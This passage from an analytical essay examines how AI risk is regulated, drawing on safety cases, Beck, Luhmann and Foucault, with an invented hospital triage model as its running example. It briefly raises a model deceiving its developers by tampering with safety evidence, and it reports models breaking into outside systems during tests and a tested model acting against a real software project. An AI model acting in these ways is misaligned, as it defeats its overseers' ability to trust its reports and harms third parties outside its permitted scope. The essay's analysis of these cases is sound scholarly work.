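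Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company must acknowledge in its reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution is small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report. Other frameworks include similar comparisons. Meta's threshold, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

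### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Anthropic's request for a "strong argument" resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. British regulators have long used safety cases for hazardous industries, and Anthropic borrows from that method. For AI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

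A safety case has an advantage over a checklist because it gives critics specific premises to dispute, while a box marked "tested" does not. If a developer argues that its model cannot help build a weapon because the model failed a test of that ability, a critic can object that the testers never let it reason step by step. The developer then cannot rely on the result until someone repeats the test with such reasoning allowed.

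The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year before the fire, and Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on it would have revealed the danger. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved when it handed the safety case over.

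This is the worst form of the substitution claim, because the document gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but short ones written by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming the system was safe.

AI developers could fairly easily repeat the mistake. Their models have no 30-year record, but a company that has released many models without a catastrophe may make the same assumption. A safety case also has to change when the system does. Google DeepMind once said it would update its safety cases in response to new tests and revised threat models, but a later version of its framework says only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

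Anthropic's promise to investigate "the case for risk" is closer to what Haddon-Cave wanted. Its policy also raises a problem the Nimrod's engineers did not face. AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a safety case, and a model trying to deceive its developers could tamper with the evidence.

### Too much paper or too little risk management

The Nimrod case fits Power's view that documents can displace safety. In an April 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Malcolm Murray took the opposing view that AI developers have too little rigorous risk management for it to displace anything. Murray also co-wrote the SaferAI study, which draws its criteria partly from nuclear power, although he warned in the commentary that nuclear power changes too slowly to teach AI much.

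If documents displace safety, companies under pressure to document should produce longer frameworks with fewer firm limits, and companies with better frameworks should have models no safer than those of other companies. If Murray is right, the frameworks should lack basic steps, and adding a missing step should make a company safer in the way the step was intended to.

The basic steps are indeed missing. Power's critique hardly applies yet to a company that has not defined how much risk it accepts and has nobody to audit its work. Some evidence also suggests that a framework can improve safety. Anthropic says its policy was a "forcing function", a public goal that made different parts of the company do work they would otherwise have put off. Williams and Freund report that the company put great effort into the safeguards the old policy required for its weapons threshold, and that those safeguards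 are still in place. This is the company's own account of its success, but the safeguards include classifiers that outsiders can test by attacking them.

The evidence for Power's argument comes mainly from the later revisions to the frameworks and from the law. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it added Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals, so its documentation grew as its firmest limit disappeared. Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold. California punishes developers for departing from their frameworks more readily than it questions the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's yearly review does not cover outcomes.

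But neither view explains the retreat from pause commitments very well. By its own account, Anthropic dropped its promise because competitors might not stop. Paperwork and unfamiliarity with risk tolerance were not the reasons. Better auditors or fewer forms would not have changed what competitors did, but a rule that bound all developers might have.

On present evidence, Murray's diagnosis describes the content of the frameworks better, and Power's is a good warning about what may happen once lawmakers and auditors rely on them. The decisive test would be whether companies with higher-scoring frameworks have safer models, but no one has yet made that comparison. Counting incidents would not settle the question, because candid companies would look worse. Anthropic, which came first in both gradings, also told investors that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during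 tests. It would be fairer for one outside team to attack every company's safeguards with the same techniques for the same amount of time, and to repeat the attacks after each company revises its framework. The results would support Murray's diagnosis if higher scores went with stronger safeguards and adding a missing step made the safeguards harder to defeat, and Power's if scores rose while safeguards stayed equally weak.

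## Risk society and organized irresponsibility

A frontier safety framework assumes that a developer can find dangers by testing and that someone will be held responsible for releasing the model. Ulrich Beck doubted both assumptions for the most dangerous modern technologies. He wrote mainly about nuclear power, chemicals, genetic engineering and the climate. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) mentions artificial intelligence once, among the technologies that could one day let individuals wage war.

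### Manufactured risk and the rules of proof

A manufactured risk is a danger that comes from human decisions, usually as a side effect of a technology that does what its makers intended. Beck's example is CFCs, a family of coolants. They worked well, and nobody suspected them of harming the atmosphere until 1974, about 45 years after CFCs were discovered, when two chemists proposed that they were destroying the ozone layer. People once blamed famine and plague on gods or nature, but a manufactured risk always raises the question of who made the decision.

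Beck argues that the most serious of these risks have effects across borders and generations, cannot be calculated reliably, and cause damage that money cannot make good. He calls the larger process reflexive modernization, in which modern societies increasingly have to deal with the results of their own success. Science and government then become part of the problem they are supposed to solve. A developer is arguably in this position when it uses one AI model to check the output of another because there is too much for people to read.

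Beck's most useful concept for studying regulation is "relations of definition", which he modeled on Marx's "relations of production". It concerns the power to decide what counts as a risk, rather than the ownership of factories. It covers who must show that a product is dangerous or safe, who has a right to which information, what counts as proof and who decides on compensation. The introduction to the English edition of Beck's *Risk Society* (1992) criticizes the "pole position" that technical experts have in these matters.

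Much can depend on the standard of proof, as in the example of the hospital with the sepsis model. Suppose 50 patients aged 75 or over died of sepsis in the year before the vendor's update and 60 in the year after, and that the update caused all ten additional deaths. The chance that it caused any given one of the 60 deaths is 10/60, or about 17 percent. If each family has to show that the update was more likely than not the cause, all 60 families will fail, even though ten people died because of the update. The vendor would fail if it instead had to show, before release, that the update was harmless.

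Access to information could change this result. Anyone who still had the old version of the model could run it on the 60 patients' records and see which patients it would have ranked as urgent. That would leave far fewer deaths to explain. But the vendor may have deleted the old version, and the families may have no right to ask for it.

### Old rules for new dangers

Beck argues that rules made for calculable accidents can make incalculable dangers look managed. Industrial societies learned to live with factory and railway accidents because these accidents were limited, had traceable causes, and happened often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency. Victims or their families could also be compensated. Safety limits, liability and insurance depend on these conditions.

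Authorities then apply the same rules to dangers that do not meet the conditions. They have a reason to do so, since it is politically damaging for a minister to admit that nobody knows whether something is safe. Beck recalls ministers who had their children eat hamburgers to prove that everything was under control. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) writes that the promise of security grows along with the risks and that "cosmetic or real interventions" have to keep renewing it.

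The rules also cover only what can be measured. If nobody can prove a cause or estimate a probability, no limit has been exceeded and the danger goes unrecorded. A society can therefore comply with every limit while the danger grows.

The final step depends on people taking the lack of a recorded problem as reassurance, and they often do not. Beck thought each disaster made the public more suspicious of official promises. He also wrote of "cosmetic or real" interventions, so he did not think every safety measure was for show. Lawmakers, too, sometimes distinguish compliance from safety. The EU's AI Act has a procedure for systems that meet all its requirements but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

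The sociologist Dean Curran used Beck's theory in 2018 to argue that the risks of the digital economy, including AI, were receiving too little political attention. That criticism is now out of date in Europe. A related criticism, made by Følstad and Brandtzaeg in *Risk Society and AI* (2025), still applies: developers and regulators usually assess AI systems one at a time, although some risks come from all the systems in use together.

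Suppose 500 hospitals use the same triage model, and an update causes each of them to miss two more patients a year. No hospital will notice, because its figures vary by more than that from year to year, but together they will miss 1,000 more patients annually. Følstad and Brandtzaeg propose that researchers, companies and the public share data and findings about AI risks openly. Sharing would work in this case because the increase would be visible in the pooled figures. But this means the danger was calculable all along, and the hospitals lacked only a reason to combine their records.

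### A supply chain in which everyone complies

Beck developed the idea of organized irresponsibility in an argument with fellow German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In 1986, Luhmann described modern society as a set of systems, each able to deal with a problem only in its own terms. Business deals with prices, politics with majorities, law with guilt and science with truth. Beck, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), accepted much of this description but found it alarming. If science, business and politics produce a danger jointly, each can avoid responsibility by pointing to the limits of its own role.

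Beck's definition of organized irresponsibility combines two German words. Institutions are in charge of something (*Zuständigkeit*), but nobody can attribute the result to them (*Unzurechenbarkeit*). He also used the term for global financial markets, where competition leaves no participant strong enough to change direction alone. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave a similar reason, that its competitors might not stop.

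The hospital's vendor is a smaller-scale example. Suppose it built its triage tool on another company's general-purpose language model, and the update included a new version of that model. One night an 81-year-old woman arrives with sepsis but no fever. The tool gives her low priority, she waits four hours, and she dies.

| | What it did | Which rule it followed | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
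| Model developer | Released a more capable model | Tested the model for dangerous abilities and published a report | That a triage tool depended on how the model distributed its scores |
| Application firm | Moved its tool to the new model | Repeated its standard test, in which accuracy rose | That the hospital had set its own alert threshold for older patients |
| Hospital | Kept using the tool | Produced monthly reports, with a miss rate below its 8 percent limit | That the tool now missed 22 percent of older patients with sepsis |
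| Clinician | Saw patients in the recommended order | Followed the triage protocol | That the tool had become worse for patients like this one |

All four actors can be named, and each had a job to do, but no breach of duty connects any of them to the death. Følstad and Brandtzaeg write that AI risk lacks "clearly demarcated responsible actors", partly because so many companies build on models made by others. This case is instead closer to Beck's own account, in which institutions have responsibilities but these are spread so widely that none of them covers the harm. Applying his concept to a single supply chain is still an extrapolation, because he had whole branches of society in mind.

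The medical director's signature does not settle who is responsible. She accepted a residual risk of 20 missed patients in the older group, based on tests of a version of the tool that the hospital no longer uses. The clinician is in a worse position. Under the tool's instructions, she must use her own judgment, but she has seen too few of the wrongly ranked patients to tell that there is a pattern. Beck described the same problem with genetically modified food, where governments that could not establish the long-term risks left the decision to the "responsible consumer", an appeal to responsibility that he called cynical.

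A division of labor does not have to end this way. The hospital's contract could have required the firm to report any change in how the tool distributes its scores. The hospital could also have repeated its own test before an update went live, or broken down its monthly report by age. Any of these steps would probably have revealed the problem. Lawmakers could also make one party liable for the harm regardless of fault, which would give that party a reason to demand information from the others.

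Beck would presumably reply that institutions do not take such steps because ignorance protects them. That may be true of the application firm, which would have to pay for more tests and might not like the results. It is less convincing about the hospital, whose staff see the patients die. One invented case cannot settle the empirical question of whether supply chains usually leave such gaps open.

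### Insurance as a test of control

Beck wanted to recognize dangers beyond control without relying on experts who had a stake in the technology, so he looked to private insurance. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a danger, so their refusal to cover it should count for more than an engineer's assurance that it is safe. Mythen, in *Ulrich Beck A Critical Introduction* (2004), counts the breakdown of insurance among the three pillars of the theory. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, also places risks that nobody can calculate or insure at the theory's center.

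The attacks of September 11, 2001, tested this criterion. *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) follows the debate through hearings in the US Congress. Insurers faced claims of around $40 billion under policies that had included terrorism at no extra cost. Fifteen days after the attacks, they told Congress that offering such coverage would become impossible. In 2005, an industry representative still called a terrorist attack "an uninsurable event for all practical and theoretical purposes".

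The aviation director of New Orleans airport gave Congress figures that suggested otherwise.

| Offer to the airport | Terrorism coverage | Premium | Premium per $1 million of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks, as part of a policy for nearly all risks | $300 million | $321,000 | $1,070 |
| Just after September 20 | None | | |
| First new offer | $50 million | $450,000 | $9,000 |
| Second new offer | $50 million | Just over $300,000 | About $6,000 |
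| Additional coverage, offered in late October | $100 million | $573,000 | $5,730 |

Within about a month, terrorism coverage had gone from unavailable to very expensive to somewhat cheaper, before the government had provided any support. Insurers had found a price at which they were willing to guess at the risk, although nobody had learned to predict terrorist attacks.

Congress still passed a law in 2002 that required the government to share the losses from future attacks. The law was supposed to last three years, but Congress extended it in 2005 and again in 2007. Bougen concludes that Beck's idea was influential even though the facts did not support it. The claim that terrorism was uninsurable helped the industry obtain public support for what became a lucrative business.

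Ericson and Doyle (2004) studied the same events in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*. They found that insurers compensated the victims' losses reasonably well and then, together with the government, reorganized the market so that coverage could continue. They think this challenges many of Beck's claims. Their book *Uncertain Business* extends the point to insurance against early death, disability and earthquakes, where the data are often missing, contradictory or ignored. On this view, insurers have always covered risks they understood poorly.

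Beck can fairly answer that the government backed the market, so private insurers did not carry the danger alone. In 2002 he said that businesses, insurers and states would have to negotiate over who paid for terrorism. This makes his position more realistic but weakens the test, because an insurer that refuses coverage may simply be negotiating for better terms.

A policy is also weaker evidence about a danger than Beck's criterion requires. Huber (2002) explains in *Conceptualising Insurance* that insurers choose which risks to cover, set conditions in the contract and pass part of the risk on to other insurers. An insurer could cover the hospital for up to $1 million per claim but exclude any failure that affects more than one hospital, which would leave the worst outcome uninsured.

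Some insurers have sought to exclude AI risks from their policies, while others have begun to cover them. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London also began to sell coverage for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected.

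These exclusions do not prove that AI is beyond control, because an insurer can have a good reason to refuse a risk it can calculate perfectly. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the hospitals' failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500, so the insurer can manage with modest reserves. If all the hospitals use the same model and any failure would affect them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

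Insurers may therefore refuse a calculable risk and accept one that nobody can calculate, as they did at the airport. Their refusal mainly shows that they cannot spread the loss or do not yet know what to charge. This is still useful information about AI, because dependence on a few widely used models is a real danger that separate tests at each hospital would not reveal.

Organized irresponsibility can persist even when an insurer pays. According to *Risk, Insurance, and (the Social Construction of) Responsibility*, people who transfer a risk to an insurer also transfer responsibility. The family of the woman who died might receive a check from the hospital's insurer without anyone explaining why the tool ranked her low. But an insurer that expects to pay such claims may also insist that the hospital retest each update, which would give someone in the chain a reason to ask why the tool ranks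 patients as it does.

### Technologies tested by using them

Beck also argued that some technologies can be tested only by using them, which makes everyone part of the experiment. Engineers normally try something on a small scale, learn from the failures and then expand. In his 2006 lecture, Beck said that this approach often fails because a society cannot permit "just a small amount of nuclear energy" or of genetically modified food.

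For AI, this is partly wrong. The hospital could run a new version in the background for a month and compare its rankings with the nurses' decisions, without anyone acting on the rankings. A developer can give a model to a few hundred users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Neither is possible with a nuclear reactor or a crop that spreads its pollen.

Some effects, however, appear only after wide or long use. A month-long trial cannot show whether nurses will lose the ability to recognize sepsis after relying on the tool for five years, and a trial in one hospital cannot show what happens when 1,000 hospitals have the same failure on the same day. Beck's claim is sound for these effects, which are also the ones that concern Følstad and Brandtzaeg.

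Testing can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, acted against a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Beck did not live to see such models, and comparing the incident with his work is an extrapolation. But it fits his concern, because a test meant to reveal a danger before anyone was exposed drew in people who had no part in it.

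Cutting the model off from the outside world would have protected the project, so the incident does not show that AI can never be tested safely. But testers cannot observe how a model would behave with internet access if it has none, so stricter isolation makes a test less realistic. Testers have to choose between more isolation and more realism, and the people who could be affected by that choice usually do not know it is being made.

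### One person's risk, another person's danger

Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger offers a different way to understand such cases. In Huber's account, people face a risk if they can influence the decision that may lead to harm, and a danger if they can only suffer the effects. The test was a risk for the institute and a danger for the people who ran the software project. Likewise, the hospital took a risk when it installed the triage model, while the patient in the waiting room faced a danger.

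Beck thought the most serious modern threats were new in kind because of their scale and because nobody could calculate them. Luhmann distinguished risk from danger by who makes the decision. A patient faces a danger, however precisely the hospital has measured the model's error rate, because she did not choose the model. Luhmann's distinction explains better than Beck's theory why people object strongly to AI systems whose errors are limited and well documented.

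The distinction also exposes a difficulty in the EU's AI Act, which is supposed to promote "trustworthy" AI. Trust matters most when people can refuse something they do not trust. But many of the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk are used on people who cannot refuse, such as job applicants, students and asylum seekers, and a rejection leaves them just as badly off whether or not they trusted the system.

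A second objection, based on Luhmann's approach, concerns how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. Much of the harm the Act aims to prevent is to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. These rights often conflict, and courts and parliaments have to weigh them case by case. Deciding which systems endanger them enough to count as high-risk is therefore a political judgment. The European Commission may add a system to the high-risk list if its risk is at least as great as that of the systems already there. The Act lists factors to consider but gives no formula for comparing, say, a risk to privacy with a risk to health.

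A political judgment can still be a good one. Elected politicians negotiated over the list, and people who dislike the result can campaign to change it. The objection has more force when the details pass to technical standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Beck would call it a relation of definition when a committee sets an acceptable error rate and thereby decides how much unequal treatment to accept, but the result looks like engineering.

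Beck thought Luhmann's theory led to resignation, because no one can ask a society to do better if its parts can only follow their own logic. He wanted people who suffer the side effects of a decision to have a right to take part in it. Luhmann's distinction helps to identify those people, and Beck gives a reason to include them. At the hospital, older patients or their representatives could join the committee that sets the limit on missed cases. They could ask why a single limit covers all ages even if they did not understand the model.

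### How new, and how incalculable

Critics have long argued that Beck exaggerates how much has changed. Mythen finds his historical account weak. The plague spread across continents in the fourteenth century, yet Beck contrasts modern hazards, which cross borders, with earlier ones that stayed within one place and time. One contributor to RCC Perspectives' collection on Beck asks how relevant the theory is to people outside the rich countries of the North.

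Mythen also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between calculable and incalculable risks. At the height of Britain's crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, experts' estimates of how many people would develop the human form ranged from 100 to 1 million. Such a range is almost useless for setting an insurance premium. But an uncertainty can become a calculable risk once evidence of harm comes in, so "incalculable" may describe what people know at a given time rather than the danger itself.

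AI risks include both kinds. Anyone with the records can count the sepsis patients a model misses, but there are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that a future model will escape human control. Beck's theory fits the second case much better, and applying it to the first can do harm. If the hospital's managers called the failures among older patients an unforeseeable effect of a complex technology, they would have an excuse for not counting them.

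## Governmentality: risk as a way of governing

Whoever decides which failures to count has some power over what an organization does. Scholars who follow Michel Foucault begin their analysis with this kind of power.

### Theft, smallpox and the 8 percent limit

In his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault compared three ways of dealing with theft. A law forbids it and sets a punishment. Discipline adds surveillance, and prisons that try to reform the thief. Under the third approach, which he called security, officials ask how many thefts to expect in a year, what it would cost to prevent them and how much theft the country can tolerate. He compared responses to disease in the same way. Medieval towns expelled people with leprosy, and later authorities confined the residents of plague-stricken towns to their homes and inspected them. In the eighteenth century, doctors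 began to calculate how many people of each age died of smallpox, and whether inoculation would save more people than it killed.

Newer methods operate alongside older ones. At the hypothetical hospital with the sepsis model, the law forbids negligence, supervisors monitor whether nurses follow the triage protocol, and managers tolerate missed cases up to a limit of 8 percent.

In his lecture of February 1, 1978, Foucault defined governmentality as the "institutions, procedures, analyses and reflections, calculations, and tactics" that make it possible to exercise power over a population (quoted on the blog emptywheel). *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) uses a shorter definition, the "conduct of conduct", which means steering how people behave. This wider sense suits AI better because companies and standards bodies write many of the rules.

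### "There is no risk in reality"

François Ewald, Foucault's former assistant, developed the idea through a history of workplace accidents, which he describes in *The worry of uncertainty*, an interview in Politique Internationale. Nineteenth-century lawyers argued at length about who was liable when a worker was hurt. They eventually settled on treating accidents as an "occupational risk" for which the employer had to pay. The injuries themselves had not changed, but nobody had to find a culprit for each one, and insurers could count and price them.

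In a 1991 essay, Ewald concluded: "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." He added that anything can become a risk, depending on how one analyzes the danger. The French sociologist Robert Castel described a similar change in psychiatry and child welfare. Administrators combined risk factors instead of examining a person and judging whether he was dangerous. One French system used factors such as the mother's age and marital status to select newborns for a social worker's visit. Nikolas Rose and Pat O'Malley took a similar approach to madness and life insurance in chapters of Baker and Simon's *Embracing Risk*.

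The sociologist Mitchell Dean went furthest, in *Risk, calculable and incalculable*, a chapter in Deborah Lupton's edited collection (Lupton, 2009). For Dean, risk is a set of ways of "ordering reality" so that people can calculate events and act on them. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of an incalculable risk, or of a society whose risks used to be calculable and no longer are. Dean was directly attacking Beck, who thought modern dangers were real, growing and increasingly beyond calculation.

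Dean's claim is hard to accept if taken literally. The model missed 30 percent of older patients with sepsis before the geriatrician raised her concern, and some of them could have died. A more moderate reading is that the danger already existed, and the hospital turned it into a risk by measuring its rate, setting a limit and making someone responsible for it. Beck could agree with most of this, since his "relations of definition" also concern who decides what counts as a risk.

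Beck and Dean would still disagree about whether the world has become more dangerous. If the number of recorded AI incidents doubled in a year, Beck would look for an increase in harm, while Dean would look for new databases and new categories of harm. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by counting the same kind of harm in the same way in both years, but only for harms that people were already recording.

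Ewald himself left more room for Beck's concern. In the interview, he calls risk "a fiction", meaning a way of thinking about events, but he excludes events for which the data are too poor to estimate probabilities: "The limit of risk is uncertainty". *The return of Descartes’s malicious demon* (Ewald, 2002) describes a newer approach, precaution, under which governments consult science more for the doubts it raises than for its knowledge.

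### One danger, three register entries

The hospital's risk register shows how much depends on the way people describe a danger. Before treatment, the model missed 40 of 800 younger patients with sepsis and 60 of 200 older ones. The team could have described this problem in the register in at least three ways. The whole example is invented, including the lawsuits in the table.

| Type of risk | What the team counts | What would be enough to resolve it | Effect on older patients |
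|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | 100 missed cases, against a limit of 80 | Missing 20 fewer younger patients | None, since the model still misses 60 |
| Unequal treatment | Older patients are six times as likely to be missed | A lower alert threshold for older patients | Fewer missed cases, more false alarms |
| Legal costs | Five lawsuits a year at $400,000 each | A contract that makes the vendor pay | None |

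All three entries are accurate, so an auditor checking the register against the facts would find no fault. Power's theory is about records that become detached from the work or distort it. Scholars of governmentality ask what a record leads people to do, even when it is accurate. Elsewhere, Dean groups their questions under four headings: what becomes visible, which knowledge counts, which techniques people use and what kind of person or organization results.

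Only some patients are visible in the hospital's records. The team tested the model on patients doctors had diagnosed with sepsis. Someone who gave up waiting, went home and died there undiagnosed is not in the data, so she is not counted in any miss rate.

Medical experience was enough to get the geriatrician's worry into the register, but the hospital changed the threshold only after a test produced the 30 percent figure. If a nurse suspects that the tool ranks quiet patients too low, nobody can test this on last year's records, because staff did not record who was quiet. Her suspicion may be as sound as the geriatrician's, but it will probably stay at the bottom of the register.

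The techniques are the score, the limit, the threshold and the signature. Once the hospital has set a limit, people at the monthly meeting can discuss whether the miss rate is below 8 percent without asking why 8 percent is acceptable.

Finally, the register changes people's roles. A manager becomes a "risk owner", and a nurse has to supervise a machine as well as treat patients. Everyone over 75 becomes part of a risk group, including a fit 76-year-old who sets off a false alarm.

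Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a register that listed every worry in full would be useless. A critic therefore has to show that the register leaves out something important and that another description would have led to a better decision. Criticism of the unequal treatment entry meets this test, but a complaint that risk management "reduces" patients to numbers does not.

### Who has to manage the risk

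Responsibilization means making people or firms manage a risk themselves and answer for the result. It differs from Beck's organized irresponsibility, in which nobody can be held to account for a harm, because it assigns the task to someone, whether or not they can carry it out.

Ewald says that from the late nineteenth century societies pooled individual risks through institutions such as social security, but now "the notion of risk is shifting from the social to the individual". He dislikes the morality that goes with this shift, in which risk-takers deserve honor and cautious people should be ashamed. His history of workplace accidents shows that responsibility can also move away from the individual, since employers ended up paying for injuries that workers might otherwise have borne alone.

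The EU's AI Act assigns tasks to developers and the firms that use their systems. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, keep logs, report serious incidents by set deadlines and use what they learn in their risk management, according to CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025). *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the Act's duties as "regulated self-regulation". The state requires companies to examine themselves, but its authorities can still evaluate a system, ban it or have it withdrawn. A developer under such rules has to think like a regulator and imagine how others might misuse its product.

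Deployers, the organizations that use a system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and share performance data. These duties make sense for the hospital because it knows its patients' diagnoses and the vendor does not. But the hospital cannot see why a new version ranks patients differently, so it can report failures more easily than prevent them.

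Individual users get much less help. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes and that people should check the answers. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 50 questions about her medicines in a year and it gets 2 percent of them wrong, or one on average. She doesn't know which one, so she would have to check all 50, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each. The developer could correct the same error once for everyone who asks.

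Applying the concept of responsibilization to these three cases is an extrapolation, but the cases suggest when it is reasonable. The developer can test and change the model, the hospital can compare its output with diagnoses, and the woman can do little except stop using it. Giving a task to the party best able to do it is ordinary good regulation. The criticism applies when the task goes to someone who lacks the information or means to do it, particularly if a better-placed party then does less.

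### Governing AI and governing people with AI

Writers on AI also use "governmentality" in a quite different sense. In 2013, the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns described "algorithmic governmentality", in which software collects data on people's behavior, finds correlations and uses the resulting profiles to anticipate what they will do. The software can then steer people by changing what they see or what others offer them, without persuading or ordering them to do anything.

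The triage model is a way of governing patients, because it affects who waits. The risk register is a way of governing the hospital and its vendor. Similarly, a hiring tool sorts applicants, while New York City's audit law applies to employers. Tighter control of organizations can reduce control of individuals, as when the AI Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring restricts what companies may build so that they cannot rank citizens in that way. But both can also increase together. For example, auditors may need more data on applicants' race and sex to check whether a hiring tool treats them equally.

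Hasib and Eko combine the two in what they call "techno-governmentality". They studied the AI Act and a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which together run to 195 pages without annexes. They developed categories from Kant's ethics and from Foucault, tested them on 10 to 15 percent of the text and then used them to classify both documents line by line. They found that both documents refer to dignity and autonomy but rely heavily on monitoring, classification and risk assessment. They also argue that the Act's reliance on self-assessment lets technical compliance replace the protection of rights, and that technical bodies make value judgments in which the public should take part.

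The last two points are plausible and do not depend on Foucault. The evidence for techno-governmentality is weaker. Hasib and Eko quote lawmakers' warning that live facial recognition can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance". Lawmakers gave this as a reason to restrict police use of the technology, so it is poor evidence that the Act itself governs by surveillance. Hasib and Eko are right that the Act still lets the police use it in some cases, such as searches for missing persons. But their summary table has the same text about the Act under "risk-based regulation" and "privacy, fairness, and security", so it contains no separate evidence on the category that matters most for their conclusion.

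### Risk and the European market

Two other studies trace where the AI Act's idea of risk came from. In the conference paper *Risky Applications*, Galan and Schmidt examine the European Commission's 2021 proposal using genealogy, Foucault's method of tracing how a concept that now seems obvious acquired its meaning. They ask what risk can mean when a technology keeps changing and its effects are unknown, and what follows when private companies help define risk through technical standards. They see continuity with the EU's older product safety rules. This continuity helps explain why the Act treats a triage model somewhat like a machine that a manufacturer can test and certify before sale, although the model's behavior also depends on the hospital that uses it.

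Paul (2023), in *European Artificial Intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, argues that the Commission used risk to create a market. By banning a few uses and promising tight control of others, it could present European AI as a trustworthy brand. The University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act* adds that the aim was to compete with the United States and China. Paul works in the tradition of cultural political economy, but shares the Foucauldian interest in how the way a problem is described changes what governments do.

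Paul draws on published texts and on interviews with policy experts connected with the Commission and its expert group on AI. She argues that two standard explanations of the risk-based approach are incomplete. One is that officials chose it because it solves problems rationally, and the other is that organizations adopt it to appear legitimate, which is close to Power's view. If she is right, Power's focus on organizations protecting themselves misses an important economic motive.

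Safety rules with a commercial motive can still be genuine. Food companies profit from hygiene rules that make customers trust them, and the rules also make the food cleaner. Paul's argument explains why officials found risk attractive, but one would still have to look at outcomes to learn whether it protects people.

### What risk regulation leaves out

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), reaches some similar conclusions through legal analysis. She argues that lawmakers had other options, such as bans or lawsuits, and that choosing risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. Regulators tend to assume that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it. They deal best with harms they can count, and can make a political decision look technical. Risk regulation usually does not compensate the injured. The lighter kind common in AI also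 lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide when injured people bring claims and companies change in response.

The triage model fits this description well. The hospital responded to the 30 percent miss rate by adjusting the model, and nothing in the register provides for the family of someone the model missed. But NIST's framework lists avoiding a risk as an option, and the AI Act contains bans. Lawmakers can also combine risk rules with a right to sue. Kaminski describes tendencies, so one ban does not refute her, but researchers could count how often organizations abandon a risky system.

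She also distinguishes four models of risk regulation, which makes sweeping criticism of "risk" harder to defend. The last column of this table applies them to the invented hospital.

| Model | Origin or example | What it could mean for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk assessment | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | A regulator estimates deaths and sets a limit |
| Democratic oversight | US environmental law | The hospital publishes an assessment and the public can respond |
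| Directing regulators' effort | United Kingdom | Inspectors visit the hospitals with the riskiest tools first |
| Enterprise risk management | NIST's framework | The hospital sets its own limit and keeps a register |

A critic who objects that hospitals set their own limits has an argument against the last model but not against the first.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some harms from AI should not be called risks, because for the most capable models nobody knows either the probability of a harm or the full range of possible harms. The AI Act nevertheless sorts systems into risk levels, with no explanation of how lawmakers arrived at the probabilities. Fry also asks whose harms count, and thinks the Act's categories give too little weight to harms such as a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returning mostly pictures of Black women.

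These are separate problems. Better measurement would not solve the first. In the second, anyone can count the pictures in a search result, but the dispute is about whether lawmakers consider the harm important.

Fry's best evidence that risk depends on who calculates it comes from research on food inspection. Inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all worked under the same European rules on risk-based inspection, but they used very different scoring methods and reached different results. Fry acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about how the risk-based model works in practice for AI.

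Lawmakers can take precautions without knowing the probability of harm, so a rule can be useful without one, though the word "risk" is then misleading. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act's category of "systemic risk", which covers the most capable general-purpose models, mostly stands in for what nobody knows about them, and so turns uncertainty into a legal category without resolving it.

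### Can the approach be wrong?

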